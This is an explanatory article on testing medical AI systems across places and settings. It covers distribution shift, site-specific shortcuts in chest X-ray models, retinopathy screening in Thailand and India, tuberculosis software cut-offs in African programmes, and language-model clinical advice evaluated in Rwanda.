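# Geographic and contextual diversity in evaluating AI systems

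## Why one test score does not carry over to other places

Geographic and contextual diversity in AI evaluation means testing an AI system in more than one of the places, languages and working conditions in which people will use it. Developers test most systems more narrowly. They collect cases with known answers from one source, train the system on some of them, and count how often it is right on the rest. The score is a good forecast for further cases from that source but a weaker one for a clinic with older machines, a language with little text online or a city with different road habits, and people cannot tell this from the score alone.

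A setting is the place and conditions in which people use a system, including who they are and their language, equipment, staff, infrastructure and local rules. Moving a system can change several of these at once. In *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat*, the radiologist Datta describes a private Delhi hospital whose engineers and doctors built a system to read chest X-rays. It reached 95% accuracy on their own test data, and a health centre in rural Sonipat then began using it. The X-ray machine there was older and its images grainier, the patients had a different burden of tuberculosis and occupational lung disease, and the centre had no radiologist to catch mistakes. A later quality check found the reports so poor that the project shut down. Datta calls the story "not a completely hypothetical scenario" and gives no figures for the clinic, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't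 measure the transfer gap, which is the difference between a system's performance in its training setting and in a new one.

### Robustness, fairness and generalisation

Testing in a second setting can answer three separate questions: whether the system performs as well under the changed conditions (robustness), which people its errors affect (fairness), and whether it learned the task or cues peculiar to its training site (generalisation).

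People often treat robustness and generalizability as the same thing. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, has a single entry for "robustness or generalizability". An example from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows why it helps to keep them apart. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so X-rays that show a collapsed lung often show a tube as well. A network that had only learned to spot tubes could keep its score at every hospital that treats patients this way. It would be robust across those hospitals without having learned to detect a collapsed lung, so it would miss one in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

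A model's fairness may not carry over to other places even when its overall performance does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. They measured unfairness as the gap between patient groups in the rate of errors that leave a sick person untreated, which for most findings is the miss rate. Networks with better overall performance in Boston also tended to perform better elsewhere, but the fairness gap was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and patient attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the new data, so a hospital relying on the Boston fairness figures would have chosen badly.

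### What changes between one place and another

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Different kinds of shift require different remedies.

The mix of cases may differ between places. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prediction model built from hospital admissions and then used by family doctors. Hospital patients are sicker, and often a doctor has already selected them for referral. Family doctors see the same illnesses earlier and in milder form.

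A system's inputs may differ between places even when the underlying cases are the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Once the model becomes a phone app, people record their coughs with whatever microphone their phone has. Similarly, a regional accent changes the sound that reaches a speech recogniser, even when the words are the same.

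The right answer for the same input may differ between places. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks this as the most severe form of shift. For example, two countries may recommend different first-choice drugs for the same infection because the bacteria in one of them have become resistant. The same patient description then has two correct answers, and a system that learned one country's guideline will be wrong in the other, with nothing in the input to indicate the problem. Definitions can also change. Butler and colleagues cite sepsis, whose official criteria changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, so the label came to cover a different set of patients.

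Staff in different hospitals may use the same output differently. In one hospital, a warning may prompt a specialist to take a second look, while in another, staff may use it to decide who goes home. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* notes that a new predictive algorithm may also change clinical practice, and therefore the data the algorithm later receives.

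In the usual notation, X is the input, Y is the right answer and P is a probability distribution. In the simplest case, a change in the mix of cases alters P(Y) but not P(X|Y), which describes how each condition appears in the input. A new scanner changes P(X|Y), while a new guideline changes P(Y|X), the right answer for a given input. The notation has no term for how staff use the system, which can change the consequences of an error without changing X or Y, so a test on stored data cannot detect that change.

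Case mix alone can move a score a long way. Take an invented system that is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. Where common cases make up 90% of the total, its score is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 91.5%.

Where they make up only 30%, the same system scores

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 70.5%.

The score has dropped by 21 points although the system has not changed. A system can also get worse and still score well. If its accuracy falls to 92% on common cases and 55% on rare ones, but it is used in a place where 99% of cases are common, it scores 91.6%, and anyone looking only at the overall score would conclude that its performance had carried over perfectly. (The frequency of a disease has a related effect on how likely a positive screening result is to be correct.) Evaluators can guard against this by reporting a separate score for each subgroup, meaning a part of the test data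 such as one clinic, language or age group. Anyone who knows the local mix can then recalculate the overall score.

That sum assumes that the 95% and the 60% carry over, and they may not. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data differ and reweight them to correct for a different mix of patients, but this barely helps. The model fails because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the investigators need to calibrate the measurements instead. Butler and colleagues add that in health care several kinds of shift usually occur together.

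Combined shifts can also lead a system to learn misleading patterns during training. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes a prostate cancer model trained on scans from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of younger men, but meant for ordinary clinics with weaker scanners and older patients. When image quality and age vary together in the data, a model may learn that image quality predicts cancer.

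### Pneumonia detection across three US hospital systems

In 2017, a neural network called CheXNet became known for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays at what its developers called radiologist level. Its training and test images both came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. Zech and colleagues rebuilt the model to test how well it worked elsewhere, which to their knowledge nobody had yet done for networks that read X-rays.

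Researchers assembled 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing pneumonia detection. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

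| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 at home, 0.717 here | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on data from one hospital did worse at the other hospital than at its own. Oddly, the network trained on data from both hospitals ranked patients far better in the pooled test, where it scored 0.931, than at either hospital alone, where it scored 0.733 and 0.805.

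The explanation is that pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays carried the label, than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). If we randomly pair a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it from the pooled set, nearly three quarters of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a trivial model that reached 0.861 by ignoring the image and scoring every patient by the hospital's pneumonia rate.

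A network could exploit this only if it could tell the hospitals apart. The team trained a separate network to do so, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One cue was a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Even within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates.

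To test whether unequal disease rates caused the problem, the team built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia at 5% overall. As the link between hospital and disease grew stronger, the network scored higher on new patients from the two hospitals but lower on patients in Indiana. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, it scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

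This experiment is the most convincing part of the study, since the natural comparisons are harder to interpret. Indiana supplied only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, and neither single-hospital network showed a statistically detectable drop there. The labels also differed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility. Pooling the hospitals' data did not clearly do harm in Indiana, where the jointly trained network scored highest of the three, but the 0.931 was a poor forecast of its score there.

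### Site-specific cues in newer models

Larger successors to the small networks of 2018 pick up the same kind of cue. Pathology foundation models learn from huge collections of unlabelled tissue images, and other developers adapt them to particular diagnoses. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of them and traced mistakes in cancer type to similar-looking images from the same medical centre, since each centre stains and scans tissue in its own way. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 and could identify the source hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy. That information is not harmful in itself, and in 13 of the 20 models a typical image still lay closer to the same kind of tissue from another hospital than to different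 tissue from its own. It becomes dangerous when one hospital supplies mostly malignant samples and another mostly benign ones, because a model can then predict the diagnosis from the stain.

A model can also keep ranking cases well in a new place while the decisions based on its scores become much worse. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. For one network, the average AUC, a measure of ranking, fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the findings that could be compared, probably because radiologists had labelled those images more carefully. The problem was the cut-off, the score above which an output counts as a positive result. With the NIH cut-offs, the network's sensitivity for fluid in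 the lungs (the share of people with the condition whom a test flags) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, where it flagged only one of the 121 X-rays showing the condition. Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, can change with the cut-off in the same way.

### Testing outside the training site

External validation means testing a finished system on data from a site that had no part in building it. Many systems never undergo it. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found external validation in 27, with a median fall in accuracy of 6.4 percentage points. The size of the fall depends heavily on the task. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, another review, lists brain-scan models that held their accuracy at a new hospital and a handwriting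 model whose accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when tested on a language absent from its training data.

Testing at one external site shows only how a system performs in one more place. In distributed evaluation, several bodies or sites test the system under a shared plan and combine their results, which also lets them check whether results differ between sites by more than chance. Where privacy rules or ownership keep records from leaving a hospital, federated evaluation sends the model to the data, and only the scores leave each site.

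## Eye and tuberculosis screening software in new clinics

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors can often prevent the blindness it causes if they find it early. Health services therefore regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, and specialists read the pictures. When Google brought its reading software to Thailand, the country had around 4.5 million patients and 200 retina specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year.

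Nurses took the photographs and sent them to a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that many nurses could tell that a photograph was abnormal but not how serious the damage was. The nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and typically got an answer one to two weeks later. Google's software could in principle grade a photograph in under ten minutes, so patients could learn the result before going home.

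Tests on stored photographs had gone well. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports that the software detected moderate or worse disease with 96.9% sensitivity and 95.6% specificity on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. But all of those images were clear enough to grade, so the test could not show how often a nurse would take a picture that the software couldn't use.

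### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Beede's team visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the software, which rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set quality, to avoid grading pictures it was likely to get wrong. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures came out blurred or partly dark.

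Beede (2020) points out in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that an experienced clinician can sometimes still judge a photograph that the software refuses. What counts as readable varies with a clinician's equipment and experience. Nurses were frustrated when the software refused a photograph in which they saw no sign of disease. Some lost time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted.

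Accuracy tests don't usually count it as an error when software rejects a picture as ungradable, but in these clinics rejections caused problems for some patients. Under the study's original rules, every patient with an ungradable picture had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. The researchers changed the rule during the study so that eye specialists first reviewed the rejected pictures alongside the patients' medical records and referred only those who needed it. This saved some patients a trip without any change to the model, but specialists had to do some of the reading that the software was supposed to take over.

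Slow internet connections also delayed screening, because the software ran on remote servers and the clinics had to upload each picture. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the staff screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

The nurses also saw benefits. When the software worked, they could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Several hoped to learn from its grades, or to use them as support when doctors dismissed the nurses' readings ("They don't believe us", one said). Interviews and observation are a good way to find such problems, but they can't measure how much disease the software caught.

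### Accuracy in use in Thailand and India

In the prospective study *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested screening software on 7,651 patients as they arrived at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its result on the spot, a regional retina specialist also read every image as a safety check, and a separate panel of specialists supplied the reference answer. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists. Specificity was 95.4% for the software and 95.5% for the specialists.

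The software read pictures about as well as specialists did, in the same country where nurses had struggled to take pictures it would accept. The study found that 2,412 patients (31.5%) needed a referral, but that count combines eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many were referred only because their images were ungradable.

In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) accepted the study's accuracy results but questioned what followed from them. Retina specialists did the second reading in the study, and specificity might be lower if the national programme's existing graders, who are not retina specialists, took over. Yuan and Lee also called several expected benefits "implied but unproven", including that patients who get an instant result are more likely to attend their referral appointment. A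 referral is of little use where no specialist is available to treat the patient. To learn whether screening with the software saves sight, researchers would need a trial that follows patients over time.

The largest published check of the software in routine use comes from southern India, where Aravind Eye Hospitals had used it to screen more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the software on a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. Three US eye doctors graded each photograph. For severe disease, the software's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It rated four severe cases as only moderate, which was still enough to trigger a referral.

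Those percentages cover only pictures clear enough to grade. The software rated 20.9% of the photographs ungradable and the doctors 13.1%, so a good part of the software's rejections came from its stricter standard. It rejected 32.5% of the pictures of people over 60 and 14.9% of the rest. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, explain that the software's developers set the quality standard high to protect the accuracy of the grades, and that an institution could in principle choose a different one. The study also left out photographs on which the three doctors could not agree, which probably removed some of the hardest cases and raised the accuracy figures.

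Indian staff reduced the harm from refusals by taking up to three photographs of each eye and, if none was usable, giving the patient drops to widen the pupil and trying again. The software refused 20.9% of sampled pictures, but the share of patients who went home without a grade may differ.

Google has since handed much of the expansion to local companies. In February 2025, Wang (2025) announced a plan for about a million free screenings in poorer Thai communities over ten years in *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*. Google licensed the model to Perceptra in Thailand and to Forus Health and AuroLab in India, which together aimed for 6 million screenings but first had to seek approval from local regulators. By March 2026 the software had provided over a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia, as Hassidim and Chou (2026) report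 in *Google Research at The Check Up*. They don't break the total down by country, and it measures only use, so we can't tell from it whether a fifth of the pictures taken in Thai clinics are still refused.

### Testing operators and equipment along with the model

Pant, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* that testing the model alone leaves out much of what matters if poor light and slow uploads can decide whether a patient gets a result. The white paper, from the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI, draws on public health deployments in India. They want evaluators to begin by listing everything that can change the outcome. For an image-based screening tool, the list covers the guidance given to the person taking the picture, the quality filter, the model, the cut-off, and the rule for referring the patient or repeating the photograph.

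Pant and colleagues would then report three kinds of results separately: how well each technical part works, whether the user completes the whole task, and how far performance falls under difficult conditions such as a weak network, a cheaper phone or a new site. For screening tools, they ask developers to publish the rate of failed captures, the result at the worst site, and the number of cases missed at the chosen cut-off. Following these rules before going to Thailand would have required a developer to photograph patients in ordinary clinics and report how many photographs the software refused. The 2019 test could not measure this because it used stored images.

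The white paper gives weaker evidence for its argument than the Thai study does. It describes a project that screened for chronic lung disease from speech and coughs. The model's scores stayed stable in controlled tests, but in the field, background noise, different microphones and differences between operators made its predictions less reliable. The white paper also mentions risk-prediction systems that did well on past records but worse in use, because field data arrived late or incomplete. It gives no figures for either case, and by its own account nobody has yet validated its framework in a field pilot.

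A result for a whole system applies to one combination of camera, network, staff and software, and it may not hold after a clinic replaces any of them. Pant and colleagues therefore keep the separate scores for each part, so that an evaluator who sees the overall result fall can look for the part that caused it.

### How a tuberculosis score becomes a referral

The eye software's developers set the cut-off for its quality filter in advance. With software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, the health programme largely chooses the cut-off itself, and that choice determines how many sick people it finds and how many healthy people it sends for further tests.

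More than ten million people develop tuberculosis each year, and more than three million of these cases go unreported to health authorities, according to Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. An X-ray can reveal the disease in people who have no symptoms, but many places lack people trained to read the images. The software scores each image, usually from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The Malaysian Ministry of Health's *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray* explains that a score above the cut-off can trigger a referral for further testing. Many programmes then use a laboratory test called Xpert, which checks sputum, the mucus that patients cough up, for the bacterium's DNA.

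The tuberculosis software's score is not the probability that a person has the disease. Sung and colleagues screened 52,835 people aged 15 and over around Kampala in Uganda, in tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs, whether or not they had symptoms. Among those who gave a sputum sample, 2.9% of people who scored between 0.5 and 0.59 tested positive, compared with 23.7% of people who scored 0.9 or more.

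For most of the study, the team requested sputum from everyone who scored at least 0.1, which let them compare that cut-off with the manufacturer's recommended 0.5.

| Cut-off | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | People at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.1% | 94.8% | 2,842 (5.4%) |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 83.6% | 8,949 (16.9%) |

The lower cut-off finds about 11 more of every 100 people with tuberculosis, but it triples the number who need a sputum test, and most of the additional tests are negative. Among the people tested, about one in 8 of those who scored 0.5 or more was positive, compared with one in 83 (55 of 4,587) of those who scored between 0.1 and 0.49.

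These sensitivities also depend on a guess about people who scored below 0.1. The team didn't test this group, which made up 83% of the total, and assumed that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis. A rough calculation shows the effect. For every 10,000 people screened, the study found about 72 cases, and about 8,300 people scored below 0.1. If 0.1% of those had the disease, the cut-off of 0.1 missed about 8 cases, and its sensitivity was 72/(72 + 8), or 90%. If 0.3% had it, the cut-off missed about 25 cases, and its sensitivity was 72/(72 + 25), or about 74%. Sung and colleagues' full analysis gives almost the same drop, from 89.9% to 74.5%. The assumption hardly affects specificity, because nearly everyone with a low score is free of tuberculosis at either rate.

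### The same cut-off in different patients

A given cut-off can be too strict for some patients and too lenient for others, because things besides tuberculosis raise or lower the score.

The software's scores vary with age. In Uganda, tuberculosis was about equally common in people over and under 40 (0.8% and 0.7%), but 26.0% of the older group scored at least 0.1, compared with 9.0% of the younger group. Sung and colleagues think this is probably because older people more often have other lung conditions, including past tuberculosis that nobody diagnosed. At the same cut-off, the software clears a smaller share of older people without tuberculosis, so its specificity for them is lower.

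Past tuberculosis has an even stronger effect, because the disease can leave scars that resemble an active infection. In the Ugandan study, 344 of the 724 people who had had it before scored 0.5 or more. That is nearly half, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Earlier treatment was also associated with a positive sputum test, so some of these people did have the disease again, and a programme can't ignore their high scores.

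HIV can lower the score. The immune response causes much of the lung damage visible in tuberculosis, so the X-ray may look close to normal in people with very weak immunity. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (2026) reports results from a clinic for advanced HIV disease in Maputo, Mozambique, where software analysed X-rays from 238 patients. At the national cut-off of 0.5, sensitivity was 50% and specificity was 92%. Doctors diagnosed tuberculosis in 43 of the 143 patients whose scores fell in the normal range, so a normal score was not enough to justify sending a patient home.

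The Maputo figures are not directly comparable with the Ugandan ones because the clinic counted diagnoses that doctors had made without laboratory proof, whereas the Ugandan team counted only positive sputum tests. If the X-ray influenced some of those diagnoses, the software's true sensitivity could be even lower. But a sensitivity of 50% is so far below what a screening programme needs that these uncertainties don't change the practical conclusion.

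Differences between countries reflect all of these factors, as well as how researchers choose participants. In *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) used X-rays from 1,890 people. Of these, 91.5% had at least one symptom, 37.2% had HIV and 23.8% had had tuberculosis before. In the Ugandan study, only 43% had symptoms and 1.4% reported past tuberculosis. A cut-off chosen for one of these groups would be a poor guess for the other, even with the same software.

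The choice of which healthy people to count can affect measured specificity as much as the country does. Sung and colleagues cite three earlier studies of the same product, qXR, in which specificity ranged from just under 50% to 62% at cut-offs that gave 90% sensitivity. Their own estimate at a similar sensitivity was 83.6%. They attribute the gap to the earlier studies' counting only people with a sputum result, which in practice meant people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. In their account, this left out the many healthy people with clear X-rays, whom the software easily marks as negative. Someone who compared only the specificity figures might wrongly conclude that the software works better in Uganda.

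### How disease frequency changes a positive result

Even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a new clinic, a positive result would be less likely to be correct where the disease is rarer. The World Health Organization (WHO) updated its targets for tuberculosis screening tests in August 2025 (WHO, 2025). Sung and colleagues give the minimum for a high-sensitivity test as 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. Suppose two programmes each screen 10,000 people with a product that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

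In the first programme, 500 of the 10,000 people (5%) have tuberculosis. The software flags 450 of them (90%), along with 2,850 of the 9,500 people without the disease (30%). Of the 3,300 people flagged, 450 have tuberculosis, or about 14%.

In the second programme, only 0.5% of the 10,000 people screened have tuberculosis, or 50 people, and the software flags 45 of them. It also flags 30% of the other 9,950, or 2,985 people. Of the 3,030 people flagged, 45 have tuberculosis, which is about 1.5%.

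This share is the positive predictive value. If p is the proportion of people screened who have the disease,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

The laboratories in the two programmes run almost the same number of sputum tests, but the first finds one case for about every 7 tests and the second finds one for about every 67. Specificity affects this yield more than sensitivity does, because nearly everyone screened is healthy. With 95% specificity and the same sensitivity, the second programme would flag about 540 people instead of 3,030, and about 8% of those flagged would have tuberculosis.

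The eye software in Tamil Nadu had a positive predictive value of 50.7% for severe disease, although its sensitivity and specificity were both above 96%, because only 3.7% of patients with gradable pictures had severe disease. The tuberculosis software in Maputo had a positive predictive value of 85%, although its sensitivity was only 50%, because nearly half of the patients had tuberculosis. A high predictive value can therefore result from a high rate of disease among a clinic's patients, so it is a poor measure of how good the software is.

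### Setting a local cut-off

A programme can set its own cut-off by measuring how the software's scores relate to disease in the people it plans to screen. WHO published a toolkit for this in 2021, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*.

The programme first X-rays a sample of those people, with the machine and software version it will use, and then tests their sputum. For each possible cut-off, it counts how many people with and without tuberculosis score at or above it, and how many laboratory tests would follow. It picks the cut-off that meets its goal, which may be a minimum sensitivity or a maximum number of tests. Ideally, it then checks the choice on new patients, since the cut-off that performs best in one sample often performs slightly worse in the next.

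The expensive part is testing people with low scores, most of whom are healthy. If the programme leaves them out, it has to guess how many cases it misses, as the Ugandan team did. If it includes them, it needs a lot of people. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points either way, with the usual 95% confidence, it needs about

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

people with tuberculosis. Where 5% of people have the disease, that means testing about 2,800 people, and where 0.5% have it, about 28,000. A programme can save money by testing a random fraction of the low scorers and scaling up the result, but then a handful of positive tests will determine the estimate. It also needs to record age, sex, HIV status and past tuberculosis, and to have enough cases in each group, if it wants to know whom the cut-off serves badly.

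The number of tests a programme can afford gives another way to choose. Sung and colleagues looked for the score at which about 2% of people would test positive, which means one case for every 50 tests. It differed between groups:

| Group | Score at which about 2% test positive |
|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 |

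Under these rules, a man of 30 who scores 0.6 would get a sputum test and a woman of 60 with the same score would not, because in this population she is much less likely to have tuberculosis. Separate cut-offs raised sensitivity only slightly, from 75.0% with a single cut-off of 0.65 to 76.9%, at the same specificity of 96.1%. The difference was barely significant, and it disappeared as a significant result when the team included people screened early in the study. The team also chose the cut-offs and measured their benefit on the same people, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. They call for checks in other populations and with other software before programmes rely on the result.

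Separate cut-offs also raise a question of fairness, because they find more cases overall for the same number of tests partly by missing more cases among older women. A programme might reasonably decide that a gain of two percentage points isn't worth those missed cases, especially if it has to explain the rule to patients. If the programme can pay for the tests, lowering the single cut-off for everyone would find far more cases.

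### Comparing products with different cut-offs

If every programme tunes its own cut-off, products become harder to compare. Suppose one country reports 90% sensitivity for product A and another reports 90% for product B. Both may have picked the cut-off that gave 90%, in which case a buyer can't use these figures to choose between the products. Somwe and colleagues chose their Zambian cut-off to match WHO's sensitivity target, so specificity is the informative result. A manufacturer could also present its product at a cut-off tuned to the test X-rays, while its competitors had to use their factory settings.

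A shared test can avoid this. Qin, Ahmed and colleagues ran an early version in 2021, comparing five products on X-rays from Bangladesh for use in triage, where staff decide which patients need further testing. When every product reads the same X-rays, an evaluator can set each one to the same sensitivity and compare specificities, or compare the AUC, which needs no cut-off. Both methods work even if a score of 0.5 means different things for different products.

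In WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its experts call for testing tuberculosis screening software on a standard panel of X-rays from people who represent the intended users. They consider it essential that developers have no access to those images, so that companies cannot train their software on them. WHO first recommended such software in 2021, based on evaluations of three products. In 2024 it invited manufacturers to submit theirs for a new assessment, which FIND, a diagnostics organisation in Geneva, ran on an independent platform. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six products met the standard for people aged 15 and over. WHO does not yet recommend the software for people under 15.

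WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025) evaluates community screening and screening in health facilities separately, which makes sense because the mix of patients can change the results a lot. Another WHO guideline (2025) keeps the recommendation conditional, so programmes may use the software in place of human readers, but WHO doesn't urge all of them to.

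A shared test helps a ministry choose a product, while a local test helps its clinics decide which score should lead to a sputum test. The objection to local tuning is therefore strongest where a programme publishes only its tuned result. It is much weaker if the programme also reports the AUC, the software version and the results at a few fixed cut-offs, so that others can make their own comparison. Even then, the product that does best on an international panel might not do best among, say, miners with scarred lungs, and few programmes can afford to test several products on their own patients.

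Software updates make all of this harder to maintain. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note that these products need constant re-evaluation because manufacturers update them often, unlike traditional diagnostic tests. New versions of two products had come out since the evaluations behind WHO's 2021 recommendation. An update can shift the scores, so a cut-off that found 90% of cases with the old version may find more or fewer with the new one. A programme that has kept its old X-rays and sputum results can run the X-rays through the new version before switching to it and compare the scores with those results.

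## AI advice for clinicians in Rwanda and Kenya

Tuberculosis software gives one score for one disease, and a sputum test can show whether the score was right. A large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language, gives written advice on almost any complaint, and that advice is much harder to check. Researchers in Rwanda and Kenya have tested it at three levels of evidence: the quality of written answers, the quality of care recorded in working clinics, and patient outcomes in a randomised trial. The models' answers scored higher than those of local clinicians, and clinicians who had the software made fewer errors in their notes, but the trial detected no difference in patient outcomes.

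Interest in these tools comes largely from a shortage of doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average 3.9 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the report of the Kenyan trial). Health workers with shorter training than doctors therefore provide much of the region's primary care, often with no senior colleague to ask.

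### Written questions from Rwandan health workers

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts. At one-day workshops, the workers learned to describe a typical case in a set order: the patient's symptoms, the background, their own assessment, what they had done, and their question for a clinician. They then recorded cases in Kinyarwanda on a phone app for three weeks. The resulting questions were open-ended and came from daily work, unlike those in AfriMed-QA, a large set of English multiple-choice questions on African medicine.

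Local nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings because they were inaudible, badly structured or too incomplete for a clinician to answer, which left 5,609. Like the eye software's test on clear photographs, this test leaves out poor inputs that are part of the setting, such as when a health worker calls from a noisy room or forgets to give the patient's age.

Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered the questions, as if running a telephone advice service, and so did five language models. Six senior Rwandan doctors then rated a random sample of 524 question-answer pairs, comparing one clinician's answer with the five models' answers each time. They used 11 metrics, each scored from 1 to 5:

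- agreement with medical consensus
- understanding of the question
- accuracy of knowledge
- logical reasoning
- irrelevant content
- missing information
- severity of possible harm
- likelihood of harm
- clear communication
- understanding of the local context
- demographic bias

Two doctors scored each answer separately and discussed any scores more than a point apart. They could not settle 18 of the pairs, so 506 remained.

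On questions in English, average scores were 4.56 for Google's Gemini-2-Flash, 4.53 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 4.49 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 4.16 for DeepSeek R1 and 3.99 for Meditron-70B, an open medical model. All five scored higher than the local clinicians. Gemini's lead over the general practitioners averaged 0.83 points and ranged from 0.38 to 1.10 depending on the metric. A model's answer cost less than half a US cent, while the study paid clinicians $3.80 or $5.43 per answer.

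The models may have scored higher partly because their answers were longer. The general practitioners wrote briefly, and they averaged 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important. Rutunda and colleagues think the raters favoured the models' fuller, more structured answers. A health worker might prefer a shorter answer during a home visit. A doctor on the telephone can also ask about a symptom the health worker didn't mention, but the test allowed only one question and one answer.

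The raters assessed 108 of the 524 pairs in Kinyarwanda, a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or speech for training and testing AI. Meditron produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average than in English but still outscored the clinicians. That small drop is encouraging, but it excludes Meditron and compares different questions, since the raters assessed each question in only one language. Linguists had also corrected every transcript by hand, whereas in daily use the model would receive the speech recogniser's output with its mistakes.

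### The first version of AI Consult

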